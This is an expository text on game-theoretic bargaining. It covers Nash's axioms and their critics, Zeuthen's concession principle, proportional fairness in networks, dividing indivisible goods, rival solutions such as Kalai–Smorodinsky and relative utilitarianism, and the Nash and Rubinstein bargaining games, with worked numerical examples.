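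Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise a more basic difficulty. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar under Nash's rule, the division they agree on involves no risk, so it is odd that their attitudes to risk should affect it. The negotiations might fail, but Nash's model does not include the probability of failure. Part of the explanation is that the usual theory of utility uses the same curve to represent a dislike of gambles and a declining interest in extra money. Volij and Winter therefore tried Menahem Yaari's alternative theory, in which people value money linearly but distort probabilities. Under this theory, risk aversion has no effect on how two risk-averse people divide the dollar. When both like risk, the one who likes it more does worse, so greater risk aversion helps.

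The prediction that the more risk-averse party gets less can also fail when the parties do not know each other's preferences. In a model where each side waits for the other to give in, Martin Osborne found that one party's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent, and that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. The prediction is therefore reliable only for riskless agreements between people who know each other's preferences and whose choices fit standard utility theory.

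### Zeuthen's principle

Twenty years before Nash, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining as a series of concessions in which each side considers how much risk of breakdown it can bear. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) credits John Harsanyi with translating Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showing that it leads to the same agreement as Nash's.

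Suppose the seller of the bicycle asks 95 and the buyer offers 75. The seller can accept and gain 15, or insist on 95 and gain 35 if the buyer gives way but nothing if the buyer leaves. Insisting is worthwhile as long as the probability that the buyer leaves is below (35 − 15)/35, or 57 per cent. For the buyer, who would gain 25 at 75 and 5 at 95, the limit is (25 − 5)/25, or 80 per cent. Zeuthen's principle is that the party with the lower limit concedes next, so here the seller lowers the price.

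Let S be the seller's gain at its own price and s its gain at the buyer's price. Let B be the buyer's gain at its own price and b its gain at the seller's price. The limits are 1 − s/S for the seller and 1 − b/B for the buyer. The seller's limit is higher exactly when S × b > s × B, which means the seller's proposal has the larger product of gains. The party whose proposal has the smaller product therefore concedes. In the example, the product is 175 at the seller's price of 95 and 375 at the buyer's price of 75, so the seller concedes. If the seller comes down to 84, the product there is 384, and the buyer concedes next. The concessions continue until the proposals meet at 80.

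When the two proposals are very close, the highest risk of breakdown a party would accept to get its own proposal is almost equal to the percentage by which that proposal would raise its gain. In the division of 100, both parties would accept up to a 1.5 per cent risk of breakdown for an extra dollar at the Nash solution. At an equal split, the square-root party would accept up to 1 per cent and the other party up to 2 per cent. Rasmusen builds a recent model on a related intuition, that the party with the bigger share has more to lose from breakdown and so less reason to be tough.

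Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, point out two oddities in Zeuthen's account. Each party worries that the other will walk out but never considers walking out itself. Each also evaluates its proposal as if the other could only accept it or leave, even though both keep making concessions. In their revised model, a party may leave because it gets a better offer elsewhere, and each party has some expectation of where the talks will end. If both are equally confident, the concessions still lead to the Nash solution. If one is more confident, they lead to a weighted version that favors that party. Both results assume that neither party likes risk. Without that assumption, the product can have several peaks, and a series of small concessions can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

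### Objections and counter-objections

Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992) keep the comparison of risks but drop the series of concessions. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook presents the idea as a test that a proposed agreement must pass. One party may object by demanding a different agreement and threatening an action that might end the talks. The threat is credible only if the party prefers the resulting gamble to the proposed agreement. The other party can counter if, facing the same risk of breakdown, it would rather insist on the proposed agreement than accept the demand. The Nash solution is the agreement for which every objection has a counter-objection.

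Suppose the proposed price is 70 and the seller demands 80, with a 40 per cent risk of breakdown. The seller would gain 10 at a price of 70, but the expected gain from demanding 80 is 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the threat is credible. The buyer's expected gain from insisting on 70 is 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 from accepting 80, so the buyer cannot counter and the price of 70 fails the test.

If the price is 80 and the seller demands 90, the seller would gain 30 instead of 20, so the threat is credible only if the risk of breakdown is below one third. At any such risk, the buyer expects to gain more than 13 by insisting on 80, but only 10 by accepting 90. The buyer can therefore counter the demand, and each party can counter any other demand the other could make.

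This definition refers only to people's preferences among certain gambles. We multiply only to calculate the answer, which is why Osborne and Rubinstein call multiplication a device. The definition also explains the effect of risk aversion, since a more risk-averse party has fewer credible threats and can counter fewer of the other side's. It assumes that a party can create a chosen risk of breakdown and that the other party believes it can.

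### The product as a planner's objective

Planners who have to divide something among many people also use the product, even when nobody bargains. Economists call it the Nash social welfare function. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived it from axioms in 1979. They replaced the disagreement point with an outcome that is as bad as possible for everyone, measured each person's gain from there, and ranked outcomes by the product of the gains. Because the product is zero if any one gain is zero, a large gain for one person can't make up for leaving another at the worst outcome, as it can when utilities are added.

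Trockel derives a planner's use of the product from similar conditions, chiefly that the planner treats people alike, prefers more for everyone and ignores units. Bargainers can usually discover what happens if they fail to agree, but a planner has to decide what counts as the worst outcome and measure gains from there. That choice affects who gets what. If the worst outcome is 0 for each person, (10, 40) and (20, 20) both have a product of 400. If it is 5 for each person, the products are 175 and 225, so the equal outcome is better.

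### Proportional fairness in networks

In communication networks, the natural zero for measuring gains is a connection that carries no data. Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed in 1997 that a network should set data rates so that no feasible change would make users' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. He called this proportional fairness. It is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the rates, and therefore their product.

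Suppose one user sends data across two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1, and two other users each use a different one of those links. If the long connection gets x, each short one can have 1 − x, and the product x(1 − x)² is largest at x = 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for each short connection. Maximizing the total traffic would give the long connection nothing, and equal rates would give everyone 1/2. Proportional fairness falls between these. It gives the long connection less than the others because that connection uses twice as much capacity for each unit of data.

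Prices can produce the same result without a central calculation. If each link charges 1.5 per unit of data and every user spends 1, the long connection pays 3 per unit and gets 1/3, while the short ones pay 1.5 and get 2/3. Kelly and colleagues showed in 1998 that links can reach such prices if each one raises its charge when traffic is heavy. Mobile networks apply a version of the rule to phones that share an antenna. At each moment, the base station serves the phone whose available speed is highest relative to the average speed it has been getting.

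### Dividing indivisible goods

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis et al., 2016) applies the product to goods that people cannot split or sell, such as the contents of a family home. Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a painting, a car and a clock, and each divides 100 points among the three items. Ana gives the painting 60, the car 35 and the clock 5. Ben gives them 50, 30 and 20.

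Giving each object to whoever assigned it more points would leave Ana with the painting and the car, worth 95 to her, and Ben with the clock, worth 20 to him, for a product of 1,900. Moving the car to Ben would cut Ana's total by 37 per cent, to 60, and raise Ben's by 150 per cent, to 50. The product would then be 3,000, the largest possible.

In the first division, Ben would prefer Ana's share to his own even without the painting, since the car alone is worth 30 to him and the clock only 20. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximizing the product prevents this, provided that the maximum is positive and each person's value for a set of goods is the sum of their values for the individual goods. Anyone who envies another person's share would then stop if some single good were removed from it. Some envy is unavoidable, for example when there is only one good.

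The proof again compares percentages. Suppose Ben would still envy Ana's share whichever single good were removed from it. Some good in her share must make up at least as large a percentage of the share's value for Ben as it does for Ana. Ben values Ana's share more than his own, and the difference is greater than the value he places on that good. Moving the good to Ben would therefore raise his total by a larger percentage than it lowered hers, and by enough to increase the product, which therefore was not at its maximum.

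Yuen and Suksompong proved in 2023 that, among rules that maximize an increasing function of people's utilities, only the product rule always limits envy in this way. The largest product can be hard to compute when there are many goods, and the rule also relies on people reporting their values honestly. If Ben claims that the painting is worth 80 to him, the car 5 and the clock 15, the rule gives him the painting and the clock. By his true values, these are worth 70, compared with the 50 he gets by reporting honestly, and Ana is left with the car.

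## Objections to the axioms and rival solutions

Each of Nash's four axioms has critics, most of whom propose a rule of their own. Other critics accept the mathematics but object to what it leaves out, such as how each party gained the power to make its threats or what each party is entitled to.

### Efficiency and symmetry

Few people dispute efficiency as an ideal, but strikes and lawsuits show that real bargainers often waste money they could have shared. Roth's theorem replaces efficiency with the assumption that both parties come out ahead, but both may lose in a long strike, so the theorem does not justify predicting an efficient outcome in these cases.

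The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1959) that rational expectations cannot support the symmetry axiom. The usual defence of symmetry is that no rational party would expect to concede more than an equally rational opponent. Schelling asked how anyone could identify an expectation as irrational. Suppose the buyer and the seller of the bicycle both expect a price of 70 because similar bicycles usually sell for that in their town. They will agree on 70, and both expectations will have been correct. Schelling also complained that theorists almost never define "agreement". Once they specify how people reach one, the game may no longer be the pure game without moves that Nash analyzed.

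A defender can reply that symmetry only requires any difference between the parties to appear in the model, not that real people be equals. Someone who thinks that custom favors the buyer can give the buyer's gain a larger exponent in the Nash product. Dropping symmetry without replacing it also allows some strange rules. Kıbrıs points out that the dictatorial rule, which gives one named party everything, satisfies scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also never makes anyone worse off when new agreements become available, whereas Nash's rule sometimes does.

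### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Its result differed from Nash's once the bicycle's price was capped. For example, both rules choose (5, 5) from the triangle of gains with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the second party's gain is capped at 5, the Nash solution stays at (5, 5), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (6.7, 3.3).

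Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to the axiom in their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*. According to Nakada and Nakamura, they objected that the axiom keeps the agreement the same even when the loss of alternatives changes the situation dramatically. Before the cap, (5, 5) was a compromise in which each party gave up half of its possible gain. After the cap, the second party gets the most it could get under any agreement, so only the first party has compromised. Thomson asked why the compromise should be prevented from moving against someone who has lost options in this way.

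Nash argued that parties who would settle on (5, 5) anyway lose nothing by promising each other to ignore some of the other agreements. This answers only part of the objection, because it covers only options that the second party gives up voluntarily, in a deal that leaves the outcome unchanged. When a cap is imposed from outside, the first party has made no promise to treat it as harmless. A better defence is that the second party has lost nothing it could have used as a threat, because the first party would have refused any agreement that gave the second party a gain close to 10.

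Zeuthen's process of concessions gives the axiom some support, because the parties compare only the two current proposals and never the best they could imagine. But critics can reject the process too, and David Gauthier argues against both it and the axiom in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985).

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, compare bargaining to shopping. Economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases, and agreements may likewise reveal the preferences of the bargainers as a group. A shopper who prefers apples to everything else in the shop will still buy apples when the pears run out. The independence axiom is just as natural for a group with preferences of this kind. An arbitrator acting for both sides might well have such preferences, but it is much less clear that a buyer and a seller jointly do.

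Kıbrıs describes a game, published by Eric van Damme in 1986, that also supports Nash's rule. Each party names a bargaining rule and claims what that rule would give it. If the parties cannot both have what they claim, the game caps each party's gain at its own claim and applies both rules again to the smaller set. If, in the capped triangle, the first party names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second names Nash's, they claim 6.67 and 5, which add up to more than is available. Once the first party's gain is capped at 6.67, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 5.71. The next rounds give it 5.33 and 5.16, and its claim keeps falling towards 5, while the second party's claim stays at 5. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's rule.

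The result is less neutral than it looks because the game shrinks the feasible set in every round, which favors a rule that does not lower a party's demand when the set shrinks. Anyone who thinks a party should demand less when it loses options will not accept the game as fair.

### The coarse Nash solutions

Nakada and Nakamura also weaken the axiom, but they keep the part that Luce and Raiffa attacked. For rules that may select several agreements, they split Arrow's version of independence into two parts. The first, the Chernoff axiom, requires a selected agreement to remain selected when the feasible set shrinks, as long as the smaller set still contains it. Under the second, if a rule selects two agreements from the smaller set and one of them from the larger set, it must select the other from the larger set too.

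They object only to this second half of Arrow's condition, and replace it with two milder conditions. First, an agreement selected from each of two sets must also be selected from the two sets combined. Second, if a set is enlarged and every agreement selected from the larger set was already available in the smaller one, then every agreement selected from the smaller set must also be selected from the larger one.

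Together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, these conditions lead to what Nakada and Nakamura call the coarse Nash solutions. Each of these rules defines which changes in the logarithms of the gains count as improvements. The improvements must include every change that benefits everyone and exclude every change that benefits no one, and two improvements in a row must together make an improvement. The rule selects every agreement from which no improvement is possible. Under Nash's own rule, a change is an improvement if it raises the sum of the logarithms of the gains.

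An arbitrator might use such a rule when unsure how much bargaining power each side should have. Suppose the exponents in the Nash product sum to 1, the buyer's could reasonably be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a change counts as an improvement only if it raises the product for all of these exponents. The rule then allows any price for the bicycle from 76 to 84. If a law forbids prices above 80, the rule allows 76 to 80. The Kalai–Smorodinsky price under that law, 73.33, is still outside the range. Widening the range of exponents to between one third and two thirds would include that price, but then it would have been acceptable before the law as well. The coarse solutions therefore help an arbitrator who has several criteria and cannot combine them, but they don't help someone who thinks the law should move the price.

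### Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's rule can also make a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose the efficient edge of the feasible set runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). The Nash solution is the middle corner, (0.75, 0.75). If the set grows so that its edge runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then straight down to (1, 0), the second party can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to the first, and more if the first gets anything above 0. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

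The best equal division in the larger set gives each party about 0.77. Moving from there to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's gain by 30 per cent and lowers the second's by only 9 per cent, so the product of gains rises.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced independence with individual monotonicity, which rules this out. The axiom requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows, provided that the other party's largest possible gain stays the same. They proved that, for two parties, only one rule satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. It selects the last feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the point where each party would get its largest possible gain.

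The proof resembles Nash's but uses a smaller set inside the original one. In the enlarged set above, each party's largest possible gain is 1. The set with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.77, 0.77) and (1, 0) lies inside it and is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency the solution for this smaller set is (0.77, 0.77). The enlarged set contains the smaller one and has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than 0.77. No agreement in the enlarged set gives one party more than 0.77 without giving the other less, so its solution must also be (0.77, 0.77). For other problems, scale invariance lets us choose units in which each party's largest gain is 1.

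Someone who prefers Nash's answer can say that the second party gave up a little so that the first could gain a lot, which might appeal to an arbitrator. But a self-interested second party has reason to resist, because it would do better by keeping quiet about the new agreements. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet made this point precise for groups of any size in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (1985). They showed that if people pursue their own interests and can choose how far to cooperate, a monotonicity condition is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation.

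The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can fail this wider test. In the capped triangle, it gives the first party 6.7. Lifting the cap adds possible agreements and removes none, but reduces the first party's gain to 5.

### Three or more parties

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a different problem in larger groups. Cleo is driving to a concert with one free seat, and would be equally happy to take Ana or Ben. If she takes Ana, the gains to Ana, Ben and Cleo are (1, 0, 1), and if she takes Ben, they are (0, 1, 1). The obvious agreement is to toss a coin, which gives expected gains of (½, ½, 1). But each person's largest possible gain is 1, so the rule requires equal gains. Cleo would have to give up half her gain, which helps nobody. If she can't, the only agreement with equal gains is to cancel the trip.

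Roth's *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that no other rule can fix this and keep the axioms, because efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity are incompatible for three parties. Imagine a larger problem in which each person can gain anything from 0 to 1, as long as the three gains add up to at most 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each person gets two thirds. The larger problem includes every agreement about the car and has the same maximum gain for each person, so by monotonicity Cleo should get at least as much in it as she does in the original problem. But every efficient agreement about the car gives her 1, which is more than two thirds.

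Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoided this difficulty by requiring monotonicity only between problems that are comparable in a certain sense. The resulting rule maximizes the smallest fraction, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, it selects the coin toss, and Cleo keeps her full gain.

### Comparing gains between people

Scale invariance prevents a rule from using information about how much each party cares compared with the other, which many people would want to know. Peitler imagines two people who both want the same item, which is worth $100 to one of them and $50 to the other. It seems reasonable to give it to the person who values it more, but a scale-invariant rule has to treat them as if they valued it equally. Ordinary people seem to make such comparisons when they can. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, an early experiment by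 Nydegger and Owen, subjects respected symmetry and independence but constantly violated scale invariance.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, showed what follows if we allow comparisons of utility between people. The best-known resulting rule is the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the largest equal gain available. It depends on the units of utility but not on where each person's zero is. It also satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows, however the largest possible gains change. It is the only rule that has these properties together with symmetry and a weak form of efficiency.

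Strong monotonicity can require a solution to waste possible gains. Suppose that the first party can gain up to 7 and the second up to 3, and that neither gain comes at the other's expense. One would expect (7, 3). If the parties can also choose any other pair of gains that totals at most 10, the problem becomes the symmetric triangle, whose solution is (5, 5), so the first party loses 2. The egalitarian rule avoids this loss only by selecting (3, 3) in the original problem, which wastes 4 units that the first party could have had without reducing the second party's gain.

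The utilitarian solution also compares gains, but it maximizes their sum regardless of how they are distributed. Kıbrıs notes that it ignores the disagreement point. Given a choice between gains of (4, 4) and (10, −1), it selects the second pair, although the second party would reject it. To describe a negotiation, we have to restrict the solution to agreements that both sides would accept.

An example by the economist David Pearce shows how much these choices matter. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use it to argue against a related axiom in social choice theory. One option gives four kindergarten children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000. The other cures a fifth child of a fatal illness. We can turn this into a bargaining problem by supposing that the children's parents may agree on a lottery between the two options, and that nobody gets an extra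 toy or a cure if they don't agree.

If a lottery gives the first four children the toys with probability p and otherwise gives the fifth child the cure, each of the four gains p on their own scale and the fifth gains 1 − p. The Nash product, p⁴(1 − p), is largest at p = 4/5, so the sick child gets the cure with probability 1/5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises this to 1/2. Both rules measure each child's gain only against that child's own possibilities, so they give an extra toy the same weight as a life-saving cure.

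Allowing comparisons of utility between people isn't enough to solve the problem. If the cure is worth 1,000 times as much as a toy, the egalitarian rule equalizes the gains by providing the cure with a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. Among these rules, only the utilitarian one provides the cure for certain.

The example is a strong objection to using any scale-invariant rule to make moral decisions, but a weaker one to using Nash's rule to predict what bargainers will do. A self-interested bargainer has no reason to concede more because the other person cares deeply, unless caring affects how much risk that person will take. Arbitrators also have a practical reason to be wary of comparing the two sides' stakes, since each side would exaggerate its own.

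### Threat advantage

A party with a comfortable alternative to agreement does well under Nash's rule. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that a principle that rewards people for their threat advantage cannot count as a conception of justice. He was discussing an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which a trumpeter and a pianist who live next door to each other have to divide up the evenings for playing. Braithwaite's own bargaining rule gave the trumpeter more evenings because he minded less when they both played at once. Rawls thought the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

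Amartya Sen made a similar objection in 1970. Workers who would otherwise starve may accept miserable wages, but their agreement doesn't make those wages a desirable outcome.

The earlier example of dividing 100 dollars shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a worker and an employer divide the money, the employer's utility is linear, and the worker's is the square root of everything the worker owns. Under Nash's rule, a worker with no savings gets 33 dollars, while an otherwise identical worker with savings of 100 dollars gets about 48 for the same job. A breakdown in negotiations would hurt the worker with savings less, so poverty itself lowers the wage.

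This is no objection for Binmore, who treats the solution only as a prediction. If desperate workers do accept lower wages, a theory of bargaining should predict that. The objection has more force against Mariotti's defence of the solution as impartial, because his test compares gains from the disagreement point regardless of whether that point was fair.

Arbitrators who want to use the rule can follow Rawls's suggestion and choose a better disagreement point. In the example, an unconditional income of 100 would have the same effect as the savings. Switching to another rule would not help much, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the two workers 38 and 48, and the egalitarian solution also measures gains from the disagreement point.

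### Rights and needs

Economists call the reliance on utilities alone welfarism. John Roemer, who drew attention to it in the 1980s, objected that it leaves out rights and needs. Suppose two people must divide a supply of medicine. One needs it to stay healthy, and the other wants to sell it to pay for a holiday. If the pairs of utilities they can reach form a symmetric triangle, every symmetric and efficient rule that selects a single point gives the same answer as if both were ill.

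de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, shows that welfarism is hard to justify even without any appeal to justice. He describes five problems with the same feasible set, a triangle whose sides along the axes have length 4. In one of them, two risk-neutral people can share up to $4 in whole dollars, and Nash's rule gives them $2 each. In another, the first person likes risk and the second dislikes it. Nash's rule no longer selects $2 each, but tossing a coin for the whole $4 is a solution. In a third, two people with different tastes divide four apples and four bananas, and each can take two of each fruit. Nash's framework requires the same pair of utilities in all of these problems, but nothing about the money or the fruit explains why the agreements should be related.

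Roemer tried to rebuild bargaining theory from physical goods instead of utilities. According to de Clippel, the extra condition Roemer needed was equivalent to welfarism and even harder to interpret. De Clippel's own version restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods, lotteries and preferences. It also requires that the parties' preferences about outcomes they cannot reach not affect the agreement, and that if both parties are indifferent between two lotteries and one is a solution, so is the other. The Nash solution follows, and welfarism becomes a conclusion instead of an assumption. The same approach works for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only if the parties may be bargaining over more than one good.

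This gives the Nash solution a firmer foundation, but it would not satisfy Roemer's patient. In de Clippel's version, the anonymity axiom requires that if two people swap preferences and possibilities, they also swap shares. An arbitrator violates this axiom by giving priority to a prior claim or an urgent need that doesn't appear in the list of goods and preferences. Some rights can enter through the disagreement point, for example when a court would enforce them if the talks failed, but a need that no court would enforce can't enter this way.

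### Coin tosses and relative utilitarianism

Peitler's objection to awarding an indivisible item by coin toss also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Peitler and Schlag prove that no arbitrator whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions could follow either rule.

Peitler therefore looks for a rule that an arbitrator of this kind could follow. He adds two requirements. If the rule selects an agreement when lotteries are impossible, it must still select that agreement when they become possible. And if it selects two agreements from a convex set, it must also select every lottery between them. He keeps efficiency, scale invariance and a set-valued form of symmetry, but limits independence to cases in which each party's largest possible gain stays the same. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all of these conditions. It expresses each party's gain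 as a fraction of that party's largest possible gain and maximizes the sum of the fractions.

To see why, measure gains as these fractions and suppose that the only efficient agreements are (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). By symmetry, the rule must select both. When lotteries become possible, it must keep both and add every lottery between them. The gains in each of these agreements sum to 1.4. Any other problem whose largest sum is 1.4 fits inside this one and has the same largest gains. By the limited form of independence, the rule must then select exactly those agreements in the other problem whose gains sum to 1.4.

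Rules that compare gains and rules that don't can lead to very different outcomes. The table shows the tariff, as a fraction of the maximum, that each rule would select in the negotiation between the European Union and the risk-averse candidate country, before and after doubling the Union's payoffs.

| Rule | Original payoffs | Union's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 |
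| Relative utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Many people will still feel that a coin toss is the fair way to award a single item. Peitler thinks this intuition comes from considerations that a theory should set aside. People may like to see an arbitrator treat them equally in public, in which case the toss has value in itself. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend. To remove these reasons, he imagines an unbiased arbitrator, parties who care only about the result, and a lottery machine that destroys the item with some probability and otherwise awards it at random. An arbitrator following the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would use the machine even if it destroyed the item 99 times out of 100, because any direct award leaves one person with nothing. An arbitrator following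 the relative utilitarian rule would never use it.

The thought experiment shows that Nash's rule can require an absurd sacrifice for equal chances, but not that equal chances are worth nothing. Someone might reasonably accept a 1 per cent risk for them but not a 99 per cent one. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But those arbitrators usually determine who is right under a contract, which is a different task from dividing a gain between two people with equal claims.

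Relative utilitarianism also has problems. In Pearce's example, it gives the four children their toys and never provides the cure, because four full gains outweigh one. Peitler and Schlag propose a second rule that avoids this by measuring each gain against everything that could conceivably happen to a child. They recommend it for public policy but not for bargaining, where they think fairness should depend only on agreements that everyone would accept.

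The bicycle sale is a bigger problem for the relative utilitarian rule. The buyer's and the seller's fractions add up to 1 at every price from 60 to 100, so the rule does not select one. Suppose a law forbids prices above 99. The seller's largest possible gain falls from 40 to 39, so each unit of the seller's gain becomes a slightly larger fraction, and the sum is highest at 99. A law that barely limits the seller would therefore give the seller almost the whole surplus. The same law lowers the price slightly, to 79.75, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and leaves it at 80 under Nash's rule.

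## Offers, counter-offers and bargaining weights

Most buyers and sellers agree on a price without an arbitrator and without caring whether the result satisfies a list of axioms. To find out whether they would still reach the Nash solution, we have to specify what actions each can take. This was Nash's second approach to the solution, and economists call such research the Nash program.

### The demand game

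In 1953 Nash published a game in which two parties secretly write down their demands and get them only if both can be met. Every division of the bicycle's surplus of 40 is an equilibrium. So is a failed sale in which both parties demand the full 40, because neither can gain by asking for less while the other demands all of it.

Nash narrowed this down by making the parties slightly unsure about what is feasible. Suppose they know that the surplus is at least 40 and agree that there is a 94 per cent chance that it is at least 41 and a 78 per cent chance that it is at least 42. A party that asks for more gains more if the sale goes through but makes the sale less likely. Suppose the buyer demands about 10 and the seller about 30. One more unit from either party raises the total demand equally, so it adds the same risk. But it increases the buyer's demand by 10 per cent and the seller's by only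 3.3 per cent. If the added risk is 5 per cent, the buyer should ask for more and the seller for less. The demands stop changing only when they are equal. If the chance that the surplus covers a total demand of T is exp(−100(T/40 − 1)²), which fits the figures above, each party demands about 20.20 and the sale goes through 99 per cent of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 20.

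For other feasible sets, let p(x, y) be the probability that demands x and y are compatible. The buyer chooses x to maximize x × p(x, y), and the seller chooses y to maximize y × p(x, y). At the best demands,

−x·pₓ = p and −y·p_y = p,

where pₓ and p_y are the rates at which the probability changes as each demand rises. Now draw the curve through (x, y) along which the probability stays constant. Its slope is −pₓ/p_y, which by these equations equals −y/x. The hyperbola of equal product has the same slope, so x and y have the largest product of any demands that are equally likely to be compatible. As the uncertainty disappears, the curve closes in on the efficient edge of the feasible set, and the demands close in on the Nash solution. Binmore and colleagues, who sketch this proof, apply it only to equilibria with some chance of agreement, because mutual greed can remain an equilibrium.

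The probability also has to fall smoothly as the total demanded rises. If the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 38 to 42, the risk starts to rise abruptly once the total passes 38, and demands of 10 and 28 are still an equilibrium.

Luce and Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote of the argument that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, give a reason for doubt by letting the same uncertainty affect the two parties differently. Where Nash's parties would both count on a 90 per cent chance of a deal, the buyer might act as if the chance were 81 per cent and the seller as if it were 93 per cent. This makes the buyer more timid, and the buyer's share approaches a quarter of the surplus as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. With other adjustments of this kind, Duman and Trockel can single out any efficient division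 that gives both parties something, so they conclude that Nash's division is no more stable than the rest.

Two parties who know the same facts have no obvious reason to treat the same risk so differently. Nash's version is therefore the natural one for his fully informed bargainers. But the equal split depends on assuming that the parties are alike, much as it did under the symmetry axiom.

### Alternating offers

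The parties in Nash's model cannot revise their demands, even when both would rather try again. Schelling doubted that real bargainers can often bind themselves like this, and Binmore and colleagues agree. A buyer who calls 75 a final offer, for example, will usually still listen when the seller asks for 76.

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a bargaining game without binding demands, in which two players divide a pie of size 1. The first player proposes a division, and the second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, they make the next proposal, and the players keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same share now.

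Any division is still a Nash equilibrium, because each player can threaten to refuse anything less. Rubinstein therefore required the players' strategies to be an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach. This condition, subgame perfection, rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

Suppose that whoever makes the proposal keeps x. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and no more, so x = 1 − δx, and

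x = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the first player keeps 0.526 and the second immediately accepts 0.474.

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other division is possible. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. A player who refuses an offer gets at most M in the next round, so it will accept any offer above δM. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − δM, so m ≥ 1 − δM. A player who refuses also gets at least m in the next round, so it rejects anything below δm, which means that M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Because δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

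A deadline makes a large difference if it is close. With only one round, the first player to propose keeps the whole pie. With two, the first player keeps 0.1, because the second can wait and take a pie that is still worth 0.9. The first player keeps 0.91 with three rounds, 0.181 with four and 0.837 with five. As the number of rounds grows, the share swings less and approaches 0.526.

Uniqueness also depends on how waiting hurts the players. Suppose each player loses a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of their share. If the first player loses 0.01 and the second loses 0.02, the first gets the entire pie. If these amounts are reversed, the first gets 0.01. Normally, a player with a larger share loses more from delay, which keeps the division moderate. A fixed cost doesn't have this effect because it is the same whatever share the player expects.

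Shaked constructed a three-player example in which every division of the pie is an equilibrium. The players take turns to propose, everyone must agree, and δ is at least one half. If a proposer asks for more than the expected share, all three players switch to expecting that someone who was offered less than half will get the whole pie next round. That player refuses, so the proposal fails. Even with two players, many divisions become possible if they must divide a dollar into whole cents and lose less than 1 per cent of its value each round. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that fully informed and rational players can delay an agreement when their income during a disagreement depends on a further game between them.

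### From alternating offers to the Nash solution

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game to Nash's. In one of their two versions, the players don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a probability p that the talks break down for good. Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' gains over breakdown when the first player proposes, and v₁ and v₂ their gains when the second does. Each proposer leaves the other just willing to accept, so

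v₁ = (1 − p)u₁ and u₂ = (1 − p)v₂.

It follows that u₁u₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. They lie on the efficient edge, on opposite sides of the Nash solution. As p shrinks, they move closer together, and they can only meet at the Nash solution, where the product is largest.

For example, suppose a party with square-root utility and one with linear utility are dividing $100. With a 10 per cent risk of breakdown after each refusal, the square-root party gets $36.90 when it makes the first offer and $29.89 when the other does. With a 1 per cent risk, the amounts are $33.67 and $33.00, both close to the Nash solution of $33.33, although neither party has tried to maximize a product or be fair to the other.

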